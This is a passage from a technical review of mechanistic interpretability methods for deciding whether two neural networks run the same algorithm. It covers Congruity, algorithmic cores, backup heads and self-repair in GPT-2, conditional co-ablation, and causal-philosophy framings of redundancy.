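Sun and Toneva propose a method for comparing networks without naming either one's algorithm. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm correctly describes the network at the chosen level. Two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Sun and Toneva prove that, for any two circuits with the same outputs, there is a network that runs both side by side and averages the results, so both circuits describe that network. If sharing one implementation were enough, any two methods for a task would count as the same. If they must share every implementation, A and B are different as long as some network implements only one of them. This avoids the problem that coverage had with a network that ran both methods.

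Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, particularly an unnamed one, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Sun and Toneva explain the intuition in the slides for their conference talk: if two networks use the same algorithm, suitable perturbations of one should make it look like the other. Their procedure, Congruity, works as follows:

1. In each network, find the components that the behaviour doesn't depend on.
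2. Alter those components in different ways to produce variants. Each variant should still run the original algorithm, because nothing that matters has changed.
3. Take two variants of network 1 and one variant of network 2, and run them on the same prompts. Check whether the first variant's hidden states are at least as close to those of its sibling as to those of the variant of network 2.
4. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, and repeat with new variants.

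In step 3, the distance between two networks is the error left after the best linear map, with a limit on how much it can stretch, turns one network's hidden states into the other's. Sun and Toneva map each network's states to the other's and take the larger error. Two networks can therefore be close even if they store the same information along different directions.

Let p₁ be how often network 1's variants are closer to each other than to network 2's, and p₂ the same for network 2. Then

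congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is no better than chance, so p₁ and p₂ are both ½ and congruity is 1. If each network's variants are always closer to each other than to the other network's variants, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and congruity is 0. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.8, congruity is 0.3.

This design uses the distance between two variants of one network as the cut-off below which differences are ignored. A comparison of mixtures needs a cut-off from another source.

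However, the formula also gives a congruity of 1, the score for a perfect match, when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. This can happen when network 1's variants are almost identical and network 2's are scattered widely around them. Any two variants of network 1 are then closer to each other than to network 2's, while two variants of network 2 on opposite sides of network 1's cluster are further from each other than from network 1's. The scatter depends on how many components a researcher alters and how much they affect the hidden states, which can differ a lot between a small model and a large one. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would show the difference between the networks that the combined score hides.

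Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two networks' algorithms can be, given the distance between their hidden states. The upper limit includes the width of each algorithm's set of implementations, so it says little about abstract algorithms that very different networks can implement. The lower limit is meant to show that sufficiently different hidden states imply different algorithms. If D is the distance between the algorithms and d the distance between the hidden states, it has the form

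D ≥ (d − s) / (L + 1).

Here s is an allowance for imperfect representations and slightly different outputs, and L measures how sharply hidden states change when the circuit does. But a lemma in the same paper proves that d is never larger than s under the same assumptions. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and the theorem as stated cannot show that any two algorithms differ. This follows from the paper's definition of a representation, which requires each layer's hidden state and the output to be nearly linear functions of each other, so networks with similar outputs must have similar hidden states. The evidence that Congruity can tell algorithms apart therefore comes from the paper's experiments.

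### Known algorithms, and GPT-2 against Pythia

In the first experiment, Sun and Toneva used networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and they wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1. The list 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, and the repeated 1 shows that there is a duplicate.

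The researchers turned each procedure into a transformer and then trained 100 further transformers to respond to interventions as it did. The new networks had two to six layers, varied widely in width, and were all at least 96% accurate. Networks that ran the same procedure had high congruity. The average within the group of four sorting procedures was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding groups. If the 0.43 includes each sorting procedure's comparison with itself, and those scored close to 1, the average between different sorting procedures was only about 0.24. Either way, congruity distinguished sorting from duplicate-finding almost perfectly and gave intermediate scores to procedures that share a first step.

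This is good evidence, because the networks within each group had different sizes and weights, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance. It is also an easier case than trained language models, because the variants were separately trained networks. For language models, Sun and Toneva had to make variants by altering parts of one network.

They did this for the IOI task with two sizes of GPT-2 and several sizes of Pythia. For each model they made ten variants by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its IOI circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles. They then compared hidden states on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia.

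Sun and Toneva checked these figures against two earlier circuit studies. They report that Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for the task, and that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia models use a circuit that is consistent across all sizes but differs from GPT-2's. Congruity gave the same grouping, except that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was more congruent than expected with GPT-2 medium, and the 410-million-parameter one with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the models' Name Mover Heads may have something in common.

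The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two families also differ in training text and architecture. A comparison method that detected only a model's family would have produced the same grouping. To tell whether the method detects algorithms or families, researchers would need two models from one family that use different algorithms for a task, or two from different families that use the same algorithm.

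A further experiment shows that congruity scores need a baseline. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word in ordinary text with how it labels words by part of speech. Across all kinds of next word, congruity was 0.48, higher than the average within the sorting group, although the two tasks have no obvious method in common. Scores were higher for closing brackets and for full stops and other marks that end sentences, which fits the idea that predicting these depends mostly on grammar. Comparing those scores with the 0.48 baseline is informative, but 0.48 means little beside a score from another experiment.

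### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, also compares networks without relying on the details of their circuits, but uses only part of the hidden state, called the algorithmic core. This is a small set of directions that is necessary and sufficient for the network to do a task, and that recurs in independently trained networks.

Extracting a core takes three stages and doesn't require guessing the algorithm in advance. Schiffman first records the hidden states on many inputs, calculates how sensitive the relevant outputs are to each direction, and ranks the directions by activity and sensitivity together. A direction ranks low if it varies a lot between inputs but never affects the answer, or if it would affect the answer strongly but never varies. Schiffman then tests the network with only the core kept and with only the core removed.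 If the core is right, the network should still do the task with the core alone and perform near chance without it. Finally, Schiffman fits a linear rule that describes how the core's state changes from one step to the next.

The clearest result comes from three small transformers trained from different random starting points to predict symbols from a four-state Markov chain. Each has a 64-dimensional hidden state and a three-dimensional core. The cores alone predicted 74.8% of symbols correctly, the same as the full networks, and removing them reduced accuracy to between 24% and 26%, where chance is 25%. The three cores lay in almost perpendicular directions, but a linear map could match them closely, and the linear rules fitted to them had nearly the same eigenvalues as the Markov chain. (Eigenvalues describe how a linear rule makes quantities grow, shrink or rotate, and they don't depend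 on the choice of coordinates.) A circuit-by-circuit comparison might have classed these networks as unrelated.

Correlation alone would be a weak test of whether cores match. For randomly chosen three-dimensional subspaces, the first two correlations averaged 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third clearly separated the cores, at 0.95, from the random subspaces, at 0.16. The removal tests and the eigenvalues provide more of the evidence.

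Schiffman next trained three transformers on modular addition, where sums wrapped around at 53 as hours do at 12 on a clock. All three cores represented addition as rotation, but at different sets of speeds, so their eigenvalues differed. The networks ran the same algorithm if that only requires rotation, but different ones if it also requires matching eigenvalues. Fitting the rule automatically means we don't have to guess the algorithm, but we still have to choose the level of detail at which to compare networks.

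The cores also grew during long training, from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions enough for the task stayed stable, while the number Schiffman had to remove to break the network rose sharply. The networks approached the maximum of 26 rotation speeds, although one is enough in principle.

Schiffman traces this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The penalty grows with the square of a weight's size, so it is smaller when the same total strength is split among many rotations. One rotation of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while ten rotations of strength 0.1 have a total penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. When Schiffman turned off the penalty after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed small. Wang and colleagues had doubted that training would favour perfectly redundant parts. Here, training did favour having many rotations that could each do the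 task alone, though they weren't identical.

The largest test used six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Each model's core for choosing between singular and plural verbs was a single direction. Reversing it on the prompt "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Prompts' positions along these directions correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

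For IOI, Schiffman extracted one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, less than 5% of the hidden state in every model. On new sentences, keeping only the cores preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and reversing either one switched the predicted name. Removing both reduced performance towards chance, but in most models it stayed slightly above chance.

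A linear rule connects the two cores. When the rule was fitted in one model and applied to another, it predicted on average 60% of the second core's response to a swap at the first. A rule fitted in the same model predicted 77%, and the transferred rule predicted about 0% when Schiffman shuffled the matching between the models.

This suggests that models from different families share more of their IOI method than a congruity of 0.13 would imply. The results don't directly conflict, because Schiffman did not test Pythia and the two methods compare different things. Congruity uses the whole hidden state, while Schiffman's comparison uses the few per cent that controls the answer, so two models could agree on that part and differ on the rest. Running Congruity on the cores of both families would help settle whether the low score reflects a difference in method.

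Schiffman compares the many-to-one relation between networks and functions to degeneracy in biology, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally discussed in a 2001 paper on biological complexity. Degeneracy means that parts with different structures do the same job. In the genetic code, for example, several three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same amino acid. Biologists distinguish degeneracy from strict redundancy, where the duplicate parts are identical. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for common and rare words that could stand in for each other, and these would count as degenerate.

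The biological analogy helps because it leads us to expect structure to vary and to look for what stays constant. It also gives us reason not to infer too much from shared function. Schiffman describes how the wiring of a gene network can drift over generations while its function stays the same, until crossing two lineages produces offspring that don't work. Averaging the weights of two transformers whose equivalent cores lie in perpendicular directions may likewise produce a network that doesn't work. The analogy breaks down when we define the shared function. Chemistry settles which amino acid a DNA sequence specifies, but for networks, "gives the right answer" is too broad a function to identify an algorithm, and researchers have to choose any narrower one.

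### Networks that differ only in their backups

Redundancy is a harder test for direct comparison because Congruity makes its variants by altering parts that seem irrelevant. Sun and Toneva don't discuss backup heads, so what follows is an inference from their procedure.

Suppose network 1 computes its answer with component P and also contains a component R that never affects the answer. Network 2 is identical except that it has Q in place of R. Q is the backup from the toy pair, and it acts only when P's contribution is missing.

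The result depends on how we judge irrelevance in step 1. In the IOI experiment, Sun and Toneva found the relevant heads by replacing heads' outputs with those from a sentence with the names' roles swapped. If we do this to P, it supplies the wrong name rather than none, so Q stays idle, the network's answer changes, and P counts as relevant. Replacing Q's output changes nothing, because Q is idle on both sentences. Q therefore counts as irrelevant, like R, as we would expect from Gong and colleagues' proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant part. The two networks' variants then differ only in their other irrelevant components, which scatter the variants in the same way. Each comparison is close to a coin toss, so congruity is close to 1, and by this measure the networks would run the same algorithm.

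We get a different result if we call a component irrelevant when *removing* it leaves the behaviour unchanged, which is how Sun and Toneva describe the requirement in general terms. P then counts as irrelevant in network 2, because Q takes over when P is removed, but not in network 1. Some variants of network 2 would therefore run on Q alone, and their hidden states could look quite unlike those of network 1. Removing P and Q together would produce a variant that couldn't do the task at all.

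Sun and Toneva say that the level of comparison depends entirely on which interventions researchers use to make the variants. On that view, neither result is wrong. We compare what the networks normally do if we alter only the parts that are idle in the intact network, and how they respond to damage if we also allow the removal of P. Choosing the interventions therefore involves the same decision about backups as choosing between the main-route criterion, which leaves them out, and completeness, which includes them.

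The backup Q is inactive in the intact network, so its directions rank low and the extracted core is the same for both networks. Schiffman's removal test can still reveal Q if Q sits in a later layer than the core. Removing the core from network 2 then lets Q take over, and the network keeps giving the right answer, so the core is necessary in network 1 but not in network 2.

In Schiffman's first attempt at IOI, a core located only at the end of the sentence was enough for the task in all six models, but removing it left most of the behaviour intact. Schiffman attributes this to the computation being spread over several places, and the results with two cores support that explanation. Later heads acting as backups could also contribute, at least in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found eight of them. Researchers could separate the explanations by checking whether any later head contributes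 more after they remove the core.

Congruity could also detect backups if researchers measured it twice, once on the intact networks and once after removing the main component from both. For networks 1 and 2, the first score would be close to 1, and the second would compare a broken network with a working one. But researchers would first have to find the main component, which takes some of the interpretive work that direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

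## Whether a dormant backup is part of the algorithm

Two networks can compute their answers with the same component P when only one of them also contains the backup Q. They do the same thing on every input until someone removes P, after which only the network with Q still produces answers.

If an algorithm is what a network does on normal inputs, the two networks run the same algorithm and Q is not part of it. If it also includes what the network would do when altered, Q is part of it and the networks run different algorithms. Computer programs give some support to both views. Programmers count an error handler as part of a program even if no error ever occurs, because somebody wrote it into the code. But nobody counts what a program does when a fault corrupts its memory as part of its algorithm. A trained network has no source code to consult, so we have to work out from experiments whether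 a backup is more like the error handler or more like the behavior of a program with corrupted memory.

### What researchers had found by 2024

The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small are still the standard example of dormant backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main Name Mover Heads, the logit difference on IOI sentences fell from 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11%. Wang and colleagues had measured a 5% drop. The backups' direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them individually.

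These heads are not strictly dormant, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact network, about a third of what they contribute after the damage. Even a description of GPT-2 small on normal inputs would have to give them a small share, so the dispute is only about the 1.11 that the damage adds.

A quite different model compensates too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt and each layer, they:

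1. recorded how much every layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer;
2. replaced the chosen layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 of them to average out noise;
3. recorded the later layers' direct contributions again.

McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, removing a layer lowered the score of the model's leading answer by less than the layer had directly contributed to it. The drop should have been at least as large as that contribution, since later layers also lose whatever they used from the removed layer. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally push down the leading answer's score, also pushed it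 down less once the layer promoting that answer was gone.

At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had contributed 1 point lowered the score by about 0.3. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. But the compensation at that layer was also the least like a backup, because almost all of it came from MLP blocks that lowered the answer's score by less than they had before the removal.

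Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that L10H7, one of the heads in GPT-2 small that oppose the answer, lowers the score of a word if earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

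On an IOI sentence the Name Movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head pushes "Mary" down. Without the Name Movers it has much less to push against. McDougall and colleagues removed the Name Movers and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. A head's share of the repair is its own change divided by the sum of the changes in all the later heads. L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39%, and they did it by a different mechanism from the backups':

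| | While the Name Movers predict a name | When the head attends to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | attend to it more | lower its score |
| Backup heads | attend to it less | raise its score |

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the Name Movers add 3 to the margin and the negative heads subtract 1, which leaves 2. Without the Name Movers, the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3. One point counts as repaired, although no other part of the network has supplied the name. Negative heads can give back only what they were subtracting, so they can reduce a loss but can't sustain a behaviour. The IOI answer survives, so something else must also be supplying it.

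Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from special tasks to ordinary text and removed single attention heads in models from several families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

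For many heads in later layers, the model on average made up for some of the loss when the head was removed, but rarely for all of it. The amount of repair varied enormously between words, from almost none to more than the head had originally contributed, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any single mechanism explains this repair.

Some of the repair occurred where no later component could respond. In the Pythia models, the last layer's heads have no attention head or MLP block after them, yet removing these heads often cost less than they had contributed. The cause was LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model converts it into scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the removal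 and S′ the divisor after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The score therefore falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, even though every other component does exactly what it did before.

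Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to LayerNorm. They examined one head closely, and on the words where that head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 about 91% of the time when they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text, and always when they set its output to zero. The amount of repair therefore depends on the kind of ablation. Rescaling multiplies everything by the same factor, so it can enlarge a lead but can't create one. Another part of the repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that stopped cancelling the head's output, and these sets differed from prompt to prompt.

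### Would it have happened anyway?

Philosophers of causation have a similar problem with redundant causes. A natural test for whether X caused Y is to ask whether Y would have happened without X. David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, and an ablation applies the same test to a network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses two standard cases from philosophy to show where this test fails.

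Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks arrive together, either one alone would have broken the bottle, so by the test neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the parallel version of the toy pair is an example. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there, which is called preemption. By the test, Suzy's rock still wasn't a cause, because Billy's would have broken the bottle without it, even though her rock plainly broke the bottle.

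Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and writes that simple ablations would find the first cause and miss only the preempted one, which here is the backup. That is true only if the backup restores just part of the lost effect, because if it restored all of it, ablation would miss the first cause too.

We can do better with actual causality, a framework that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed and that McGrath and colleagues suggest using. It lets us remove a candidate cause while keeping other parts of the situation as they actually were. Billy's rock in fact hit nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, because Suzy's rock has already broken it.

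In the backup version of the toy pair, Q's actual value was 0. If we remove P and hold Q at 0, the answer fails, so P was a cause and Q wasn't. In the parallel version, Q's actual value was 1, so the answer doesn't fail when we remove P and hold Q at 1. It fails only when we remove both, so the cause is the pair. An account of how a network produced one particular answer should therefore leave out an idle backup. This doesn't imply that an account of the network across all its inputs, or after an edit, should also leave it out.

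Another of Mueller's examples, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, helps to explain why people disagree about whether a dormant backup is part of the algorithm. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. In this analogy, the ablation is the boulder, the backup's response is the ducking, and the network's right answer is the hiker's survival. We wouldn't mention ducking to explain how the hiker got through a day without boulders, but we would mention the hiker's reflexes if someone asked what would happen on a more dangerous path.

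Mueller argues that these puzzles about yes-or-no causes still arise in networks, where effects come in degrees, because effects can level off. If either of two neurons is enough to drive a third close to its maximum, removing one of them changes the third very little. Researchers also tend to keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which turns degrees back into yes or no. Accepting a few missed components for the sake of a faster search is risky, because networks may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up there, so each leaves a measurable trace.

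### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Two kinds of patching can show how a pair of components combines. Noising puts one component's value from a failed run into a successful run. Denoising, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for testing OR-like structures, does the reverse. In the work on circuit completeness described earlier, Chen and colleagues distinguish AND gates, where the answer needs both components; OR gates, where either is enough; and ADDER gates, where each supplies part of the score.

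| Arrangement | Components that noising finds | Components that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | both | neither |
| OR | neither | both |
| ADDER | both | both |
| Perfect backup (Q acts only without P) | neither | P only |

Noising alone can't distinguish an AND gate from an ADDER gate, and denoising alone can't distinguish an OR gate from an ADDER gate. Using both distinguishes all three, and Chen and colleagues combine them in their search for circuits. I have added a perfect backup to the table. It fits none of the three gates, and neither kind of patching finds Q.

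Real heads rarely match a gate exactly. A rough way to place them is to divide the damage from removing both components by the sum of the damages from removing each alone. The ratio is ½ at an AND gate, because removing either component does all the damage, and 1 at an ADDER gate. It has no upper limit at an OR gate, because removing either component alone does no damage. The IOI heads have a ratio of 1.9, which puts them between an ADDER and an OR. This fits with the backups being partly active even when nothing has been removed.

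### Conditional co-ablation

Finding Q requires removing P first. Gong and colleagues turn this into a search method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set S of main components. For every other component u, the method measures the effect of removing u twice, once with S in place and once with S already removed. The score is the growth in the effect:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S) − E(effect of removing u alone).

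E is the variance of the changes in the scores of all the words in the vocabulary, with each word weighted by the probability the intact network gave it, averaged over inputs. If the network was split evenly between two words and a removal lowers one word's score by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, the average drop is 1 and the variance is 1. Lowering both scores by 2 gives a variance of 0, as it should, because equal shifts leave the probabilities unchanged.

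A component that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, however important it is. An idle backup scores high, and a component whose effect shrinks when S is removed scores below 0. The method works without knowledge of the right answer. With n candidates it takes 2n + 2 runs over the test prompts, or 284 for the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not main Name Movers.

#### Why the intact network may not be enough

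The introduction mentioned Gong and colleagues' proof that measurements on single components in the intact network can miss a perfectly dormant backup. The proof uses a tiny example. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when S is removed, and let b and n be two components that both have activation 1. The output is

base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where w is a boost to the right answer. The component n does not appear in the formula at all.

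While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing b or n then changes nothing, and the output doesn't respond to small changes in either. They also have the same activation, so any score calculated from only these three facts must rate them equally. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so removing b removes the whole boost, while removing n still does nothing.

The proof shows only that this can happen. It relies on b having no influence while S is present, but the IOI backups do have some. How much a search of the intact network misses in practice therefore has to be measured.

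#### Interactions among many components

Gong and colleagues also prove that the score reflects interactions between components. The effect of removing several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus interaction terms for each pair, each triple and so on. They show that when S is removed, u's effect changes by the sum of all the interaction terms that link u to members of S.

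Suppose that any one of three main heads and a backup head Q is enough for the right answer. Removing one, two or three of these heads has no effect, so their separate effects and all pairwise and three-way interactions are zero. Removing all four destroys the answer, so the entire effect is in the four-way term. Testing every pair would therefore miss Q, but removing the three main heads and then testing Q would reveal it. This test measures only the sum of Q's separate effect and its interactions with the main heads, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel in that sum.

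#### How well it works

On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues supplied the three main Name Movers as S and checked whether the method ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They scored each ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 for a random ranking).

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact network | 0.603 |
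| Best attribution method on the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after S, with nothing subtracted | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with LayerNorm's divisors held fixed | 0.983 |

The subtraction makes a big difference because, without it, heads that always matter outrank the ones that start to matter when the Name Movers are removed. Even at 0.941, about eight of the other 133 heads still rank above a given backup on average.

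Gong and colleagues also checked whether any damage of similar size would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in how much removing them hurt the task, and in how much it changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the Name Movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

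The benchmark somewhat favours the method. Researchers originally identified the eight backups by removing the Name Movers and watching which heads took over, and a direct measure of that change, which requires knowing the right answer, reaches 0.971. A high AUC therefore partly shows that two similar tests find the same heads. The freezing experiment is better evidence because it doesn't use the labels. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact network, so those heads couldn't respond. This is the same operation as holding Q at its actual value in Halpern's framework.

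Freezing the eight known backups reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57 (the same figure as their intact contribution, but a different measurement). Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest reduced it by 0.90. The reduction was 0.03 for the top eight from the version without the subtraction and 0.27 for eight random heads, with a wide spread. The heads that the method finds therefore carry some of the repair, and some of them are not on the original list. But with the known backups frozen, about 1.7 of the original 2.57 remains, presumably due in part to the negative heads, LayerNorm and other routes to the name.

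They also tested completeness by removing the Name Movers from both the circuit and the full network and comparing how much the logit difference fell in each. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 for the first circuit plus the method's top eight heads. Adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. However, the ranking without the subtraction gave the smallest gap, 0.18. Adding heads that matter a lot for some other reason can also shrink the gap, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a circuit has the right backups.

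Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each set of eight together with the Name Movers and compared the result with removing the known backups. Removing the method's heads came only slightly closer to removing the known backups than removing random heads did on the logit difference (0.99 against 1.24, where 0 is a perfect match), but much closer on the probabilities of all the words (a divergence of 0.17 against 0.47).

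The evidence beyond IOI is positive but weaker. Across 12 tests on four groups of heads, the score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models from six architecture families, Gong and colleagues used the method to choose heads to add to circuits for continuing repeated sequences. The chosen heads outperformed random heads in all eight models, but outperformed the model's next strongest induction heads in only five.

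The score should also fall below zero for a negative head, which has less effect once the Name Movers are gone because there is less to suppress. Conditional co-ablation looks for components that take over and leaves out those that merely suppress less. That is probably an advantage when deciding whether a network has a second way to reach the answer.

### Repair as a by-product

One reply is that some repair is an artefact of ablation. Removing a component puts the network into a state it may never reach in normal use, and its ordinary mechanisms may happen to reduce the damage. On this view, the network has no separate backup mechanism, so we shouldn't include one in its algorithm. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes a version of this argument about the IOI backups.

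*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from ordinary, undamaged runs. It compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in training, so the models learn it.

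In some of the directions that a layer used most, the next layer cancelled about one unit for every unit written, while it reinforced others. Suppose a head writes 1 unit towards the right answer in a direction that the next layer cancels completely. Removing the head then changes the answer by 0. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a repair of 0 − (−1) = 1, so the head would count as fully repaired, although its output had no net effect on the answer.

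Patrawala and colleagues also scaled a layer's output up and down and measured how the next layer responded. Doubling the output increased the opposition roughly in proportion. When they removed the output, the similarity became positive, most strongly in the earlier layers, so the next layer was supplying some of what was missing. If it only cancelled what it received, the similarity should have gone to about zero. They warn that this extreme state doesn't occur in normal use, and that the compensation may be unrelated to the correction they had found.

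None of this explains the IOI backups. GPT-2 is one of the two families without the correction pattern, and the backups keep about 80% of their growth when LayerNorm's divisors are held fixed. They also supply the right name themselves, whereas the MLP blocks and negative heads only stop suppressing it. The evidence for a stored second mechanism is therefore good for these heads, much weaker for the compensation at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, and almost nonexistent for LayerNorm's effect.

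Even so, a head that acts as a backup need not exist for that purpose. McDougall and colleagues found that the Name Movers cause the backup heads to attend less to the name. This happens in the intact network, on every ordinary IOI sentence where the Name Movers copy the name. The backups could be following a rule such as "copy the name unless something earlier has already copied it", in which case removing the Name Movers would make them copy it. Similarly, L11H10 suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already suppressed it, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. Neither the backups nor L11H10 need to detect damage to respond this way.

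If the backups follow a rule like this, the two sides have less to disagree about. A detailed description of the intact network would already include the backup heads and the condition that keeps them dormant, and would predict what happens without the Name Movers. A coarser description ("find the repeated name, discard it, copy the other") would include neither. But nobody yet knows what the condition is. The signal that keeps the backups dormant must lie mainly outside the direction in the residual stream that directly raises the score of the predicted name, because most of the backups hardly changed when that direction was removed from their input by McDougall and colleagues.

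Training history matters too. An error handler counts as part of a program partly because someone put it there to deal with errors. Dropout similarly trains a network to answer correctly while parts of it are switched off. If the GPT-2 backups come from dropout, they act in conditions that training included, and it is reasonable to count them as part of what the network learned to do. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training without dropout could have a comparable effect if it occasionally breaks components by accident.

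When comparing networks, it seems best to report the backup separately. Two networks with the same active components but different backups use the same method on the inputs tested and respond differently to damage. Knowing that the method is the same is enough to transfer a finding about normal behaviour from one network to the other, but a researcher who plans to switch off a behaviour by removing an active component also needs to know how the network responds, which requires removing the component and examining the network again.

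This way of reporting assumes that Q is idle on all normal inputs, and the IOI results can't establish that. Heads that contribute little on IOI sentences may supply the answer on other text where the Name Movers do little. Searching ordinary text, with nothing ablated, for places where the backups contribute much and the Name Movers little would test this. If there are many, the backups belong to the algorithm on either view, because the network uses them on some inputs without any ablation.

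## Whether different inputs take different routes or only seem to

If GPT-2's backup heads supply the answer on some ordinary text, GPT-2 uses a different route for that text than for IOI sentences. Researchers usually look for such differences by extracting a circuit for each kind of input and comparing the circuits. Two studies from 2026 did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In one, circuits for IOI sentences differed systematically with the order of the names or the wording, and the researchers concluded that models identify the right name by distinct mechanisms. In the other, circuits for common and rare words shared fewer than half of their connections in the larger models, yet could mostly substitute for each other.

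### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the network instead of averaging over prompts. ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the right answer's score, then looks for what made each attention head among them attend where it did.

A head's raw attention score from one token to another is

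score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s).

Here x_d is the residual stream at the token that attends (the final "to" in an IOI sentence) and x_s is the stream at the token it attends to ("Mary"). Each uₖ and vₖ are a pair of directions fixed by the head's weights, and σₖ is the strength of the pair. GPT-2 small's heads have 64 pairs each. The score is high when both streams contain a lot along paired directions. Because a stream is the sum of what earlier components wrote, the score splits exactly into one piece for each combination of an earlier component and a direction. ACC++ then works as follows:

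1. Estimate how much each piece raised the attention weight on "Mary". A head's weights add up to 100%, so a piece that raises every token's score equally counts for nothing.
2. Remove pieces from the calculation, the most important first, until the weight falls below a threshold.
3. Treat the removed pieces as the causes, and repeat the procedure for the attention heads that wrote them.

The researchers call each removed piece a signal, meaning something that one component writes along one direction and a later head reads.

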